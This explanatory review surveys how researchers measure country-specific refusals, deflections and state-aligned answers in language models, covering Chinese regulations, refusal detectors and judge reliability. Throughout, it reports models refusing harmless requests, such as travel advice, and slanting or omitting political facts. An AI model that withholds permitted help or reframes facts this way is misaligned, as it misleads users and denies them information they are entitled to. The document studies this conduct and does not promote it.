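# Measuring jurisdiction-specific refusals in language models from different countries

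## What makes a refusal specific to a jurisdiction?

Nearly all large language models decline some requests. The requests a model declines vary with the company that built it and, in part, with the country where that company operates. Researchers who study this variation look for requests that one country's models decline and other models answer, then try to find out why.

One such case is a request to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the centre of the 1989 protests that the Chinese army crushed. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, apologised and said it could not answer. Models from outside China gave factual answers to a similar question.

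R1's reply is a refusal, a response that declines the request, whether the model writes it or the service returns an error or a preset message. Models also have less visible ways of not answering. A deflection withholds the requested help without saying so, such as by changing the subject. A state-aligned answer repeats a government's official position. For example, when the same researchers asked R1 for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, it wrote a paragraph stating that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

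### Where a refusal can enter

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes a model's training from the product a company later builds around it. Refusals can come from either one.

A model cannot learn what its developer leaves out of the training text. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), requires providers to sample every source before and after collecting from it, and to drop any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Pan and Xu point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that decades of censorship have already removed much material about protests from the Chinese internet, so even a developer who filtered nothing would train on text with these gaps. Such gaps probably lead a model to lack knowledge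 or invent an answer more often than to refuse outright.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns from the collected text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It learns probabilities over possible continuations rather than a store of ready-made answers. If most of the text on a subject repeats an official position, that position becomes the likely continuation. The model could learn to refuse in the same way, since the web now contains many chatbot replies that decline a request.

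Developers shape how a model answers, including what it declines, during post-training. One method trains the model on curated pairs of instructions and responses. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the responses that human raters prefer. Post-training changes the same weights (the model's numerical parameters) that hold its knowledge, so Lin warns against picturing this stage as a removable filter on a neutral core. Because the weights change, two variants of one pretrained model can behave quite differently.

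The remaining stages do not change the model's weights. The operator, the company that offers the model to users, can add standing instructions to the start of every conversation, such as an instruction to avoid a subject. An external filter is software outside the model that blocks or replaces a question or an answer. Yu described such filters in early 2024 in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. If a question or an answer contained a sensitive term, such as a leader's name, the user had to restart the conversation. Pan and Xu found something similar on Ernie Bot, Baidu's chatbot, where certain prompts produced a suggestion to change the topic and the earlier conversation then disappeared.

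The stages a researcher sees depend on how they access the model. A consumer app can include every stage. A programming interface (API) may leave out some of the app's filters. A model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, comes without the original operator's instructions or filters. If it still refuses, the refusal must come from training, unless whoever runs the model has added their own instructions or filters.

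### Four meanings of "jurisdiction"

Studies treat four different things as the jurisdiction. The first is the developer's country, where the organisation that built the model has its headquarters. The second is the subject country, which the question is about. The third is the user's location, since a service may behave differently there because of local law. The fourth is the language of the question, which many researchers vary as a stand-in for a country. Language is only a rough stand-in, because people write Mandarin in Taipei and Singapore as well as in Beijing.

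A company's home country can differ from the country whose content rules apply to its AI service. In July 2026 the Chinese internet regulator announced that seven AI services running on mobile phones had completed its filing procedure. They included Apple's and Samsung's, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Beijing law firm 植德律师事务所. Apple and Samsung, which have headquarters in the United States and South Korea, therefore come under Chinese content rules for their users in China.

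A model's answers can depend heavily on the language of the question and little on the country it asks about. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, tested four Chinese models with the same 40 questions about 37 countries and entities, first in English and then in Mandarin. A language model acting as judge scored how far each answer replaced discussion of the country in question with material about China. On the ten most sensitive topics, the share of answers that did this substantially rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. The country named in the question made little difference, except for Taiwan, where the models failed far more often.

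The experiment is evidence about subject country and language. It has no bearing on the developer's country, because all four models were Chinese and an American model might or might not shift between languages in the same way. It has none on the user's location either. The researcher reached the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary that resells access to many of them, and typing Mandarin into an API does not make anyone a user in China. (The scores also measure the insertion of Chinese positions, which is closer to state-aligned answering than to refusal.)

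Pan and Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions related to Chinese politics, in both Chinese and English. The Chinese models refused more, and the gap between the two groups of models was larger than the gap between the languages. Because all the questions concerned China, the result doesn't show how the same models respond to questions about other countries, such as Estonia.

### Local and shared refusals

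A refusal is local when one model or one country's models decline a request that comparable models elsewhere answer. Naseh and colleagues distinguish this "local" censorship from "global" censorship, in which nearly all models decline a request regardless of who built them. Their examples of global censorship include refusals to provide instructions for weapons and cyberattacks, methods of self-harm, and sexual content involving minors.

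Prompts that models from other countries would also refuse can spoil a test of jurisdiction-specific refusals. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and found that o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model, declined about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting, so if DeepSeek's R1 had refused a large number of them, most of those refusals would have reflected caution that both models share. To build a new set, the researchers discarded every prompt that any of three American models flagged as unsafe or harmful, ran the rest through R1, and kept the roughly 10,030 English prompts that triggered what they call censorship.

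Whether a refusal counts as "local" depends on the models chosen for comparison. Because this procedure compares R1 with three American models, it can find where R1 departs from American practice but not which requests only American models decline. The set also contains fewer refusals than its description suggests. Only 2.7% of the responses were explicit refusals, and the other 97.3% were state-aligned answers in the form of standardised positive statements about China. An unusual refusal by one model may also reflect one company's practice, so jurisdiction becomes a plausible explanation only when several models from the same country decline the same request.

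### Safety or censorship?

Counting refusals can show that a refusal is local, but not whether it is a safety measure or political censorship. Regulators and critics disagree about how to distinguish the two.

The Chinese regulator's argument depends on treating political stability as one safety matter among others. In its standard, the Standardization Administration of China lists incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image and separatism under the same heading as terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The Chinese word in the standard's title, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security". On this view, every developer withholds what its own society considers dangerous. Chinese developers do so under published rules, which also treat refusing too often as a fault.

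Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote a preface to an earlier standard from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). They wrote that other countries also recognise the risks of algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, but that guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history are specific to a tightly censored internet. Pan and Xu define censorship as content restriction that a government compels companies to carry out. They think it most harms people who know little about a subject and ask in good faith. It can also affect harmless requests. DeepSeek's model declined to give them travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions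 praise Mao Zedong.

Much of the disagreement is about what the refusal protects. Bomb-making instructions endanger people under any government, whereas an accurate account of Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, mainly threatens a government's standing. The regulator lists that threat as a harm in itself. Some entries on the list, such as "false and harmful information", could be used to protect either people or the government's standing, depending on who applies them. Agreement among companies is not a neutral test either, since they may share a legal environment or a dislike of bad publicity.

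### The Chinese rules

The legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits several kinds of content, including content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires anyone offering a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter, so the law calls for changes both to the model itself and to the system around it.

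Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China and exempts research and development that involves no such service. Many summaries describe a broader scope. Pan and Xu, for example, write that the Measures require government approval of all models from China before release. The Measures do not require a Chinese model to refuse when someone runs its weights in Berlin. If it does refuse there, one likely reason is that the developer trained a single set of weights for every market.

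According to a notice from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October 2026, and another 955 applications that call an already filed model had completed a simpler registration. CEIAS gives 611 filings and 306 registrations for November 2025, so filings have doubled and registrations have tripled in about a year.

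Supervision continues after filing. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of audits in which specialised teams from the regulator checked for "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive queries. During an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had improved its blocking of political and pornographic content. A second campaign began in April 2026. According to 植德律师事务所, its first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and took down nine open-source datasets. In that phase, Alibaba improved its keyword interception, while DeepSeek added anomaly detection to data collection and preprocessing. Companies under the same rules made changes at different stages, so the rules alone do not show where a given refusal comes from.

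### The official refusal test

The Chinese standards also measure refusal directly. A provider assembles two banks of questions, draws a random sample from each and counts how often the model refuses. TC260 set out this test in February 2024, and the national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 keeps the same numbers.

| | Questions the model should refuse | Questions the model should not refuse |
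|---|---|---|
| Size of the bank | At least 500 | At least 500 |
| Coverage | 17 risks under two headings (violations of core socialist values, discrimination), at least 20 questions each | China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs, plus gender, age, occupation and health, at least 20 questions each |
| Random sample | At least 300 | At least 300 |
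| Refusal rate | At least 95% | At most 5% |

With samples of 300, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 questions from the first bank and at most 15 from the second. A model that would refuse 93% of all questions of the first kind still has about a one-in-ten chance of reaching 285. A separate test of answer content requires at least 90% of the responses to 1,000 or more questions, drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, to be free of all 31 listed risks. CEIAS describes the two tests as one, so the 5% ceiling on refusals wrongly appears to apply to the 2,000-question bank.

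The second column indicates that the state wants general-purpose models to answer at least some questions about Chinese history and the political system, since a model that declined them all would fail. The provider has to get the model to answer such questions while keeping the answers within the permitted range, and state-aligned answers are an obvious way to do both. Their large share in the R1 prompt set is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Providers of specialised models have more latitude because they can move topics outside the model's field into the bank of questions to refuse.

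The Standardization Administration of China also requires both banks to cover every language the service supports, so a provider that offers English has to test refusals in English too.

The test has weak points as a measurement. The question banks are not public, and CEIAS thinks the companies most likely write the questions for the 5% limit themselves. Neither standard includes "refusal" among its defined terms. The national standard puts the banks and the rates in an appendix marked "for reference", while its main text keeps a general duty to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously induce illegal content, and to answer all others. In its preface to the translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are. The test still matters in practice, in large part because providers have a duty to file and TC260 tells them to submit a safety assessment report when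 they do.

### The United States, the European Union and Russia

Neither American nor EU law lists political questions that a model must decline. The closest American development could instead discourage undisclosed refusals. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, published a draft policy statement on companies that advertise their systems as objective or accurate. Under the draft, such a company may be committing deception under existing law if it suppresses or steers outputs for undisclosed reasons, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所. The draft, open for comment until 31 July, creates no new ground for legal action. Because it focuses on what a company tells its customers, a disclosed political slant would be less of a problem than a hidden one.

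The same law firm describes the EU's approach as regulation graded by risk. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of July 2026 concern personal data that developers scrape from the web, so they apply more to the selection of training text than to a model's answers.

Russia has moved closer to China's approach. Goncharuk (2026), in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*, reports that the framework law signed on 26 July 2026 creates two categories, "sovereign" and "national" models, and requires both to comply with the law and with traditional spiritual and moral values. Sovereign models may use only domestic components, while national ones may include open foreign components. The developer in both categories is a Russian legal entity, so the duty depends on the developer's country, whereas under the Chinese Measures it depends on where a company offers its service.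 The Russian requirements take effect on 1 March 2027. A refusal recorded in a Russian model during 2026 therefore cannot be compliance with a duty already in force, although the developer may have started preparing early.

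## How is a refusal recognised and counted?

A refusal rate is the share of a model's responses that a person or a program has labelled as refusals. Two research teams can get different rates from the same responses because they define refusal differently or because their labelling tools make different mistakes.

### Errors, preset messages and written refusals

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) sorts refusals by how they probably arise. It covers about 156,000 responses from 14 models in up to six languages. Every prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure.

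In an error refusal, the service returns an error message, such as a notice that it blocked the request for safety reasons, instead of an answer. Researchers can find these refusals in the API's logs if they separate moderation errors from technical failures.

A canned refusal is a preset message. Noels and colleagues looked for identical replies to clearly different requests, and classed a refusal as canned if the same wording appeared at least a set number of times. Repetition is only indirect evidence of a preset message, since training can also lead a model to decline in one fixed sentence.

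All remaining refusals are generated, meaning the model composes them and their wording varies. Counting repeated responses won't find them, so a person or a model has to read each response. Noels and colleagues used a judge model, a language model that labels other models' responses. They interpret error and canned refusals as signs of an external filter, and generated refusals as a product of training.

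### Counting what a model leaves out

A model can also answer but leave something out, which Noels and colleagues call soft censorship. To measure it, they had a judge model check each description of a person against the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a list of international crimes such as genocide. For each item, the judge recorded whether the description presented the person as advancing it, harming it, both or neither.

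There is no agreed list of what a description of Stalin should contain, so the researchers compared the models' descriptions with one another. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned a point, such as an accusation of war crimes, the researchers counted its absence from any other model's description as an omission.

Nine of the 14 models come from the United States, France or Israel, and the researchers acknowledge that a mostly Western panel may overstate omissions by the other models. The rule can also miss omissions. If all three Chinese models leave out a fact that the other 11 mention, the share of models mentioning it is 79%, just under the threshold, so the rule records no omission. The rule is therefore better at detecting an omission by a single model than one shared by all of a country's models.

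Two more problems make the omission figures hard to interpret. The models reached the 80% threshold on at least one accusation for only 9 of the 57 people born in China, compared with 102 of the 408 born elsewhere in Asia, so the Chinese figures rest on very few cases. The researchers also did not control for answer length. Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan had high omission rates, but some of their omissions may be due to short answers rather than censorship. Their answers were the shortest, averaging between about 1,000 and 1,150 tokens, compared with nearly 2,900 for DeepSeek.

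### Three kinds of detector

The easiest way to find refusals is to list phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" in each language of the test and have a program flag every response that contains one. Many ordinary answers also contain these phrases, so the researcher can choose to count only short responses. This removes some false alarms but misses refusals that come with a long justification. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a simple refusal detector of this general kind caught 73% of explicit refusals.

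The researcher gives a judge model a written definition of refusal and the response, usually together with the original question, and the judge returns a label. Noels and colleagues also supplied a Wikipedia summary of the person asked about, and asked the judge whether it and the response broadly described the same individual. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "refusal".

Refusal labels depend heavily on the details of the judge's instructions. When a user asked Gemini about Michael Collins, it replied that the name could mean an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut, and the judge labelled this a refusal. Yang and colleagues gave their judges more detailed rules. For example, an apology counts as a refusal only if no answer follows. The judges also had to support their labels with exact quotations from the response, which lets other people check the labels.

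The third option is to build a classifier around human labels. The Oversight Board, the independent body that rules on content decisions at Facebook and Instagram, did this for the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a test of ten models in English. It proceeded in four steps:

1. Human experts labelled a random sample of 1,090 responses and settled their disagreements, refining the criteria as they went.
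2. The team built seven classifiers, one for each type of prompt, on a language model designed to apply written policies. They rewrote the instructions until each classifier scored 99% on F1, a measure that falls if the classifier either misses refusals or raises false alarms.
3. The classifiers labelled all 13,524 responses.
4. Human reviewers labelled a separate set of 390 responses without seeing the classifiers' decisions.

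The classifiers agreed with the human labels on 97% of the responses in that separate set. This is the more informative figure, because the team had tuned the classifiers to the first sample. The Board found no significant pattern in the errors, but there were only about a dozen (3% of 390) across ten models and ten jurisdictions, so a real pattern could easily go unnoticed.

### How much do the labels agree?

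A detector's agreement with human reviewers means little if the reviewers often disagree with each other. The Oversight Board's reviewers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.964. Alpha compares the reviewers' rate of disagreement to the rate expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Cohen's kappa is the agreement two reviewers achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), two AI reviewers labelled 3,436 responses and agreed on 96.6% of them. Each labelled a little over 40% of the responses as refusals, so they would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.966 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.93.

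The researchers then compared the AI labels with human ones on 480 responses. Two human coders reached a kappa of 0.89 with each other, and the AI labels reached 0.94 against the human consensus. The AI figure can be higher because a consensus removes some of the individual coders' errors.

The AI reviewers agreed closely on which responses were refusals (kappa 0.93), but less closely when they also had to separate full help from partial help (kappa 0.76). A further review of the disputed cases still raised the overall refusal rate from 42.9% to 45.8%, changing 116 labels to refusal and 17 away from refusal.

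Agreement figures also depend on how common refusals are. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement looks high whenever one label dominates, and recommends alpha or kappa instead. But kappa can be low when a label is rare, even if raters almost always agree. The three human experts in the study by Yang and colleagues agreed on refusal 97.3% of the time, yet their average kappa was only 0.72. Refusals made up about 5% of their labels, so they would have agreed about 90% of the time by chance. Yang and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by rare labels and was 0.97 on the same data. None of these numbers shows how many refusals a detector misses, so a study also has to report misses and false alarms separately.

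### What a refusal count misses

Deflection is a borderline case under most definitions of refusal. Liu and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it only points to official channels or answers a different, safer question, but not if it gives part of the requested help, however heavily qualified. These partial and evasive responses made up about 23% of Chinese models' political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, although disputed cases among the Chinese labels had not yet been reviewed. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models look more forthcoming in Chinese than they are.

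The Oversight Board counted a response as a refusal if the model failed to do the specific task, for example by giving both sides when the prompt demanded a yes or no, or by writing a poem with no criticism in it when the prompt asked for satire. This definition suits a test of whether models will produce political criticism, but its rates cannot be compared with those of a study that counts only open refusals.

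Refusal counts can also leave out invented facts. Noels and colleagues excluded the 8.8% of responses that did not match the Wikipedia summary, reasoning that a company is unlikely to deliberately steer its model into making things up. They checked only whether a response was broadly about the right person, so a false claim in an otherwise recognisable biography would go unnoticed. Pan and Xu, by contrast, report refusals, short answers and inaccurate answers separately.

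The opposite mistake is to count ignorance as refusal. When a model lacks information about an obscure politician, it may respond that it doesn't know the person, and a judge may label that a refusal. When Noels and colleagues asked Mistral's model about "Clara Petei", a misspelling of Clara Petacci, it replied that it relied only on its training data, and the judge recorded a refusal. The researchers tried to limit this problem by leaving out the smallest models and choosing people with Wikipedia articles in all six languages. They also point out that admitting ignorance instead of guessing could itself be a form of caution about certain people, so a single response can't show whether the model was being cautious or simply lacked the information.

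### From refusing to reframing

State-aligned answers are the largest gap, because they need not contain any refusal language. Yang and colleagues measured how often such answers occur in nine open-weight models that accept both images and text. Seven of the models are Chinese, and the other two are from Mistral and Meta.

For most of the test, the researchers asked the models to describe 200 photographs on politically sensitive subjects. For 52 subjects, they also named the person or event in text without showing a picture. In another test, they altered 14 images, in some cases leaving only a silhouette. They ran every prompt three times in Chinese and three times in English, producing 21,708 responses. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, labelled refusal and state-aligned framing separately.

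Refusals and politically slanted answers need separate labels because one response can be both. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL declined to describe a photograph of a protest banner on a Beijing bridge, and in the same reply called the banner illegal political propaganda. Other responses were slanted but were not refusals. One model described tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade, and another called a Xinjiang detention camp a vocational training centre.

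Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals became less common overall and state-aligned answers much more common:

| Model | Release | Refusals | State-aligned answers | Median length, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 characters |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 characters |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 characters |
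| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 characters |

Counting only refusals would make Qwen appear to have become more open between 2024 and 2025, because the count leaves out state-aligned answers. A keyword detector would not fix this, since the one that caught 73% of refusals flagged only 4.6% of the state-aligned answers. Three detectors based on wording and length together missed more than 80% of those answers.

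Four models from one company are not enough to establish a general trend, and the researchers present the result as descriptive. The models also differ in size, and the last has a new architecture, so changes in political training may not be the only cause. Responses also depended heavily on whether a subject was named in text or the same subject was shown in a picture. Across all nine models, text produced state-aligned answers 36.5% of the time and refusals 25.0% of the time, compared with 9.8% and 1.4% for pictures.

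State-aligned answers are also harder to label than refusals. Pairs of human experts agreed on them only 65% of the time. Each judge model found fewer than half of the cases that a majority of the experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the table.

### Detectors work better in some languages than others

A detector that performs well in English may do worse in other languages, partly because people decline requests differently. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) observed that models' refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi often avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. A judge that looks for an explicit refusal could easily miss these. The judge's labels differed from the human labels by more than 5% in 6 of the 10 languages in that study, though the labels covered safety more broadly than refusals.

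*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested whether judge models can tell compliance from refusal. The three judges usually agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time. Agreement was consistently high in English, Arabic, French and Turkish, but noticeably lower and more variable in Igbo, a Nigerian language. For South Asian languages, *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual human reviewers, but that figure covers four labels, only one of which is refusal.

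A model that is good at a language in general may not be a good judge in it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that the best safety judge in one language is not always the best in another. Tiny-Aya ranked first on a Korean general-knowledge test but last as a judge of safety in Korean.

In *AfriGuard* (2026), a refusal detector built for African languages recorded higher refusal rates in those languages, possibly in part because it could process longer texts without cutting them off.

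*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that judge models agreed fairly well across languages on refusals of requests about violence, where the signals are explicit. Political refusals may be less clear-cut. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists work that used a judge model without comparing its labels with human ones.

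### Correcting for detector error

Unequal detector error can create a difference between languages where none exists. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests in both English and Chinese. The detector wrongly flags 2% of ordinary answers in either language. It catches 95% of the refusals in English but only 70% in Chinese, perhaps because the Chinese ones are less direct. For 1,000 responses in each language, the count would be:

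| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Actual refusals | 300 | 300 |
| Refusals the detector catches | 285 | 210 |
| Ordinary answers it wrongly flags | 14 | 14 |
| Total it labels as refusals | 299 | 224 |
| Observed refusal rate | 29.9% | 22.4% |

The model appears to refuse 7.5 percentage points more often in English, but the entire gap comes from the detector's errors. Collecting more responses would not remove it, because the detector would make the same errors on those too.

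A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can undo the distortion. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the detector catches. Specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone, here 98%. The observed rate is the sum of the refusals it catches and the ordinary answers it wrongly flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

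Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Chinese, the corrected rate is (0.224 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1), which is 30%. The English figures also give 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for judge models and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

Nobody knows the detector's error rates in advance, but *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to estimate them from human-labelled responses. Sensitivity is the share of responses labelled as refusals that the detector also flags, and specificity is the share of the other labelled responses that it does not flag.

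The human-labelled set has to contain enough refusals. If humans label 200 Chinese responses and find 60 refusals, and sensitivity is estimated at 70%, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 82%. The corrected refusal rate in the example would then range from about 26% to 36%, which is wider than the gap the correction was meant to remove. Yang and colleagues also had 200 human-labelled responses, but only about ten were refusals, spread over nine models and two languages.

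When refusals are rare, false alarms are the bigger concern. If the true refusal rate is 1%, the English detector from the example flags 2.9% of responses as refusals, and two-thirds of those are ordinary answers. Noels and colleagues labelled 3.3% of their responses as refusals, so a small false-alarm rate could account for much of that total.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the corrected rate becomes unstable when the detector is weak, meaning that sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. If that value is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one. The correction also depends on how the human labellers define a refusal. If they don't count deflections, the corrected rate won't include them either.

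Error rates measured on one language or model may not apply to another. Applying the English error rates to the Chinese responses in the example gives a "corrected" rate of 21.9%, which leaves the false gap in place. The study by Yang and colleagues suggests that error rates can also differ between models from different countries. In its human-labelled sample, Claude Opus 4.7 missed all 6 state-aligned answers from non-Chinese models but only 17 of the 35 from Chinese models. GPT-5.5 missed 3 of the 6 and 19 of the 35. Chinese models gave state-aligned answers 3.2 times as often as the others according to Claude's labels, but 1.6 times as often according to GPT-5.5's.

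Yang and colleagues argue that missed cases largely cancel out when they compare the odds of a state-aligned answer in two groups. This holds only if the judge misses the same share of cases in both groups. Claude appears to have missed different shares here, although that estimate rests on only six cases. They treat Claude's 3.2 as an upper limit.

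## Which questions make a fair test across countries and languages?

A refusal rate depends on the questions as well as on the model. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used the same procedure to turn two collections of harmful English prompts into harmless questions, swapping the dangerous words for innocent ones. They then tested one set in 60 languages and the other in 44. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% of the harmless questions from one collection and 17.0% of those from the other, though the different language coverage may explain part of the gap. Comparing countries is harder still, because a question that is routine in one country can be risky in another.

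### Four kinds of question set

The quickest way to find political refusals is to ask about topics that censors have already suppressed. Naseh and colleagues derived 96 topics from China Digital Times, an independent media organisation that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They used 1,965 of these articles and other material on the site. Yang and colleagues rated a photograph as highly sensitive if its subject had a record of censorship or state suppression. Lists like these can miss topics that platforms block before anyone can post about them, because there is nothing to archive. Researchers also need to add ordinary questions to see how a model treats them. Yang and colleagues' 200 photographs included 45 less sensitive ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao.

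Researchers can use a fixed list of people to avoid choosing questions by how sensitive they are. Noels and colleagues started with Pantheon, a database of 88,937 historical figures. They applied the same criteria to every country, including a recent birth date and Wikipedia articles in all six official UN languages, which left 3,991 people. Of these, 2,371 were politicians, diplomats, military personnel, activists or political scientists. The Wikipedia criterion favours people with an international reputation and excludes, for example, a local organiser with an article only in Chinese or Hindi. Asking a model to "tell me about" someone can also miss some refusals, since the model might describe a leader's career but decline to criticise it.

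Encyclopedia text lets researchers repeat the same test over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, started with 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the text. They ran the test every two weeks with the same version of each page, so a change in refusals could not come from a change in the questions. The topics mostly reflect American public debate, so an issue that matters mainly in France is included only if Pew studies it.

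Asking a model to repeat a long text can also cause refusals unrelated to the topic. In the first run, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals cited the length of the text. Dai and colleagues later retried such pages with shortened text and counted any refusals that remained.

Other researchers ask for help with a political task, as the Oversight Board did when it requested satire. Such requests can reveal refusals that factual questions miss, but a model may decline to write political content about any country. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models assist with information operations (organised attempts to manipulate public opinion), controls for this by comparing claims critical of China with harmless political claims. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with the China-critical prompts 64 percentage points less often than with the harmless ones. Part of that gap came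 from Moonshot's API, which blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts with an error. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the China-critical prompts and 70% of the harmless ones. Without the harmless prompts for comparison, its failure to comply with the other 17% of China-critical prompts could have looked like caution about China.

The form of the request can matter as much as its subject. Naseh and colleagues converted the deleted articles to English, then had R1 summarise and translate them, and found no censorship. A test that used only direct questions would therefore overstate how often R1 avoids these subjects in other kinds of work, while summaries alone would not reveal the avoidance.

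### Lists drawn from one country's censorship

Many question sets take all their sensitive questions from what one state censors, and this is their main flaw. If that state is China, the test can find only refusals on subjects that are sensitive in China. A German model could answer every question and still refuse questions that are sensitive in Germany. The results would make local refusals look unique to Chinese models, because the researchers didn't test for any other country's.

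A more balanced test would have one list per country and put every list to every model. Researchers could then check whether models refuse more questions from their own country's list than from the others. Lists for other countries could start from their laws and political disputes:

| Country | Possible sources of sensitive topics | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Disputes over abortion, Israel and books in school libraries | Which states restrict the posting of abortion pills? |
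| Germany | Bans on Nazi symbols and Holocaust denial, and a special offence of insulting politicians | When may a German film show a swastika? |
| France | Bans on denying Nazi crimes against humanity and on glorifying terrorism, and the memory of colonial rule | How did French forces treat prisoners in the Algerian War? |
| Russia | Penalties for "discrediting" the army, and the ban on the "international LGBT movement" as extremist | What happened in Bucha in March 2022? |
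| India | Laws on insults to religion and on maps that depart from the official borders, and the blocking of a BBC documentary about Narendra Modi in 2023 | Which countries control which parts of Kashmir? |

The American list is the hardest to draw up from official records, because the Constitution protects most political speech. It would have to rely more on topics that companies avoid. For example, Dai and colleagues recorded new or rising refusals by OpenAI models in 2025 on Israel and on medication abortion.

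Some existing benchmarks contain useful material. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers ten countries, including the United States, Germany, France and India but not Russia. For each country it uses 25 types of harm common to all ten and 25 specific to that country. A language model proposed the country-specific types after searching the web for local laws and documented problems. The benchmark also includes "legal landmines", such as blasphemy laws and rules on online speech. *IndicSafe* has 6,000 prompts on subjects including caste, religion and politics. *BabelSafe* (2026) builds its questions directly from regional AI regulations in their original languages, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes ML-Bench, which does much the same in 14 languages. However, these benchmarks are mostly about harm that a model should avoid, and a test of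 political refusals also needs legitimate questions that a model should answer.

### Why equal sensitivity is hard to establish

Even with a list for every country, a higher refusal rate on one list might only mean that its questions are more sensitive. There is no common unit for comparing a prison sentence, a deleted post and a social taboo.

The laws also restrict different kinds of statement. German law bans Holocaust denial, which is false, while Chinese censors suppress accurate accounts of the Tiananmen crackdown, so refusing to write one is not equivalent to refusing to write the other. If researchers allow only questions with accurate, harmless answers, the German list will probably be less sensitive than the Chinese one, because fewer accurate statements carry an official risk in Germany. They could make the lists equally sensitive by adding harmful requests to the German one or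 removing the most censored topics from the Chinese one, but either change would hide the difference they want to measure.

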